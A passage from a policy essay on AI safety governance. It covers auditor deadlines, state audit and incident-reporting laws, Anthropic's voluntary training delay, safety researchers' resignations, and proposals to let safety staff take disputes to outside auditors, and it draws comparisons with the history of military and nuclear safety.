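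The deadlines oddly require companies to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are settled. This need not be a disaster, since an auditor could start by learning how the company works. But a company that picks and pays its own auditor under unfinished rules has a good chance of getting a lenient one. It also matters whether an auditor who finds a serious problem can delay a training run or only report the problem. Sandia's safety staff wrote excellent reports for 16 years, which suggests that reports alone may not be enough to get a problem fixed quickly.

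State laws are more binding but slow to take effect. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits don't begin until 2028. By then, developers will probably have replaced their current models several times. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California already requires developers to publish frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

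Faster reporting would help other developers learn from a breach, an improvement on the secrecy around nuclear accidents. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is unlikely to persuade an executive to postpone a valuable model. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

An executive can also choose to wait without being forced to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

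This is unusual by historical standards. The Air Force, for example, did not end its airborne alert after the accident at Palomares. The safety benefit of Anthropic's delay is less clear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But six weeks could still be valuable if staff use them to find and repair a specific weakness. Such delays also depend on one company's leaders, who could shorten the next one if a competitor moved ahead.

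Rosen's theory suggests looking at what happens to the careers of people who deliver bad news. Two departures in the autumn of 2026 are not encouraging. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, published by Digital Market Reports, reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Two resignations are weak evidence of how either company treats the rest of its safety staff, since people who raise concerns successfully rarely make the news.

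AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) goes further and urges safety-minded staff to quit. Posen and Rosen would probably disagree about this advice. If change comes mainly from outside, as Posen argues, former employees can help by telling legislators and journalists what to ask. If it comes from senior people inside, as Rosen argues, each departure removes someone who might have sponsored it. The Air Corps lost its best-known critic when Chennault left in 1937, and it went to war without the escorts he had called for.

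Safety staff would face an easier choice if they could take disagreements outside their organization without quitting. In 1990, the congressional panel on nuclear weapons proposed independent teams that could take unresolved disputes to cabinet secretaries. An AI company could give its safety employees a similar right to take a disagreement to the outside auditor, and give the auditor the power to hold up a training run until the disagreement was resolved.
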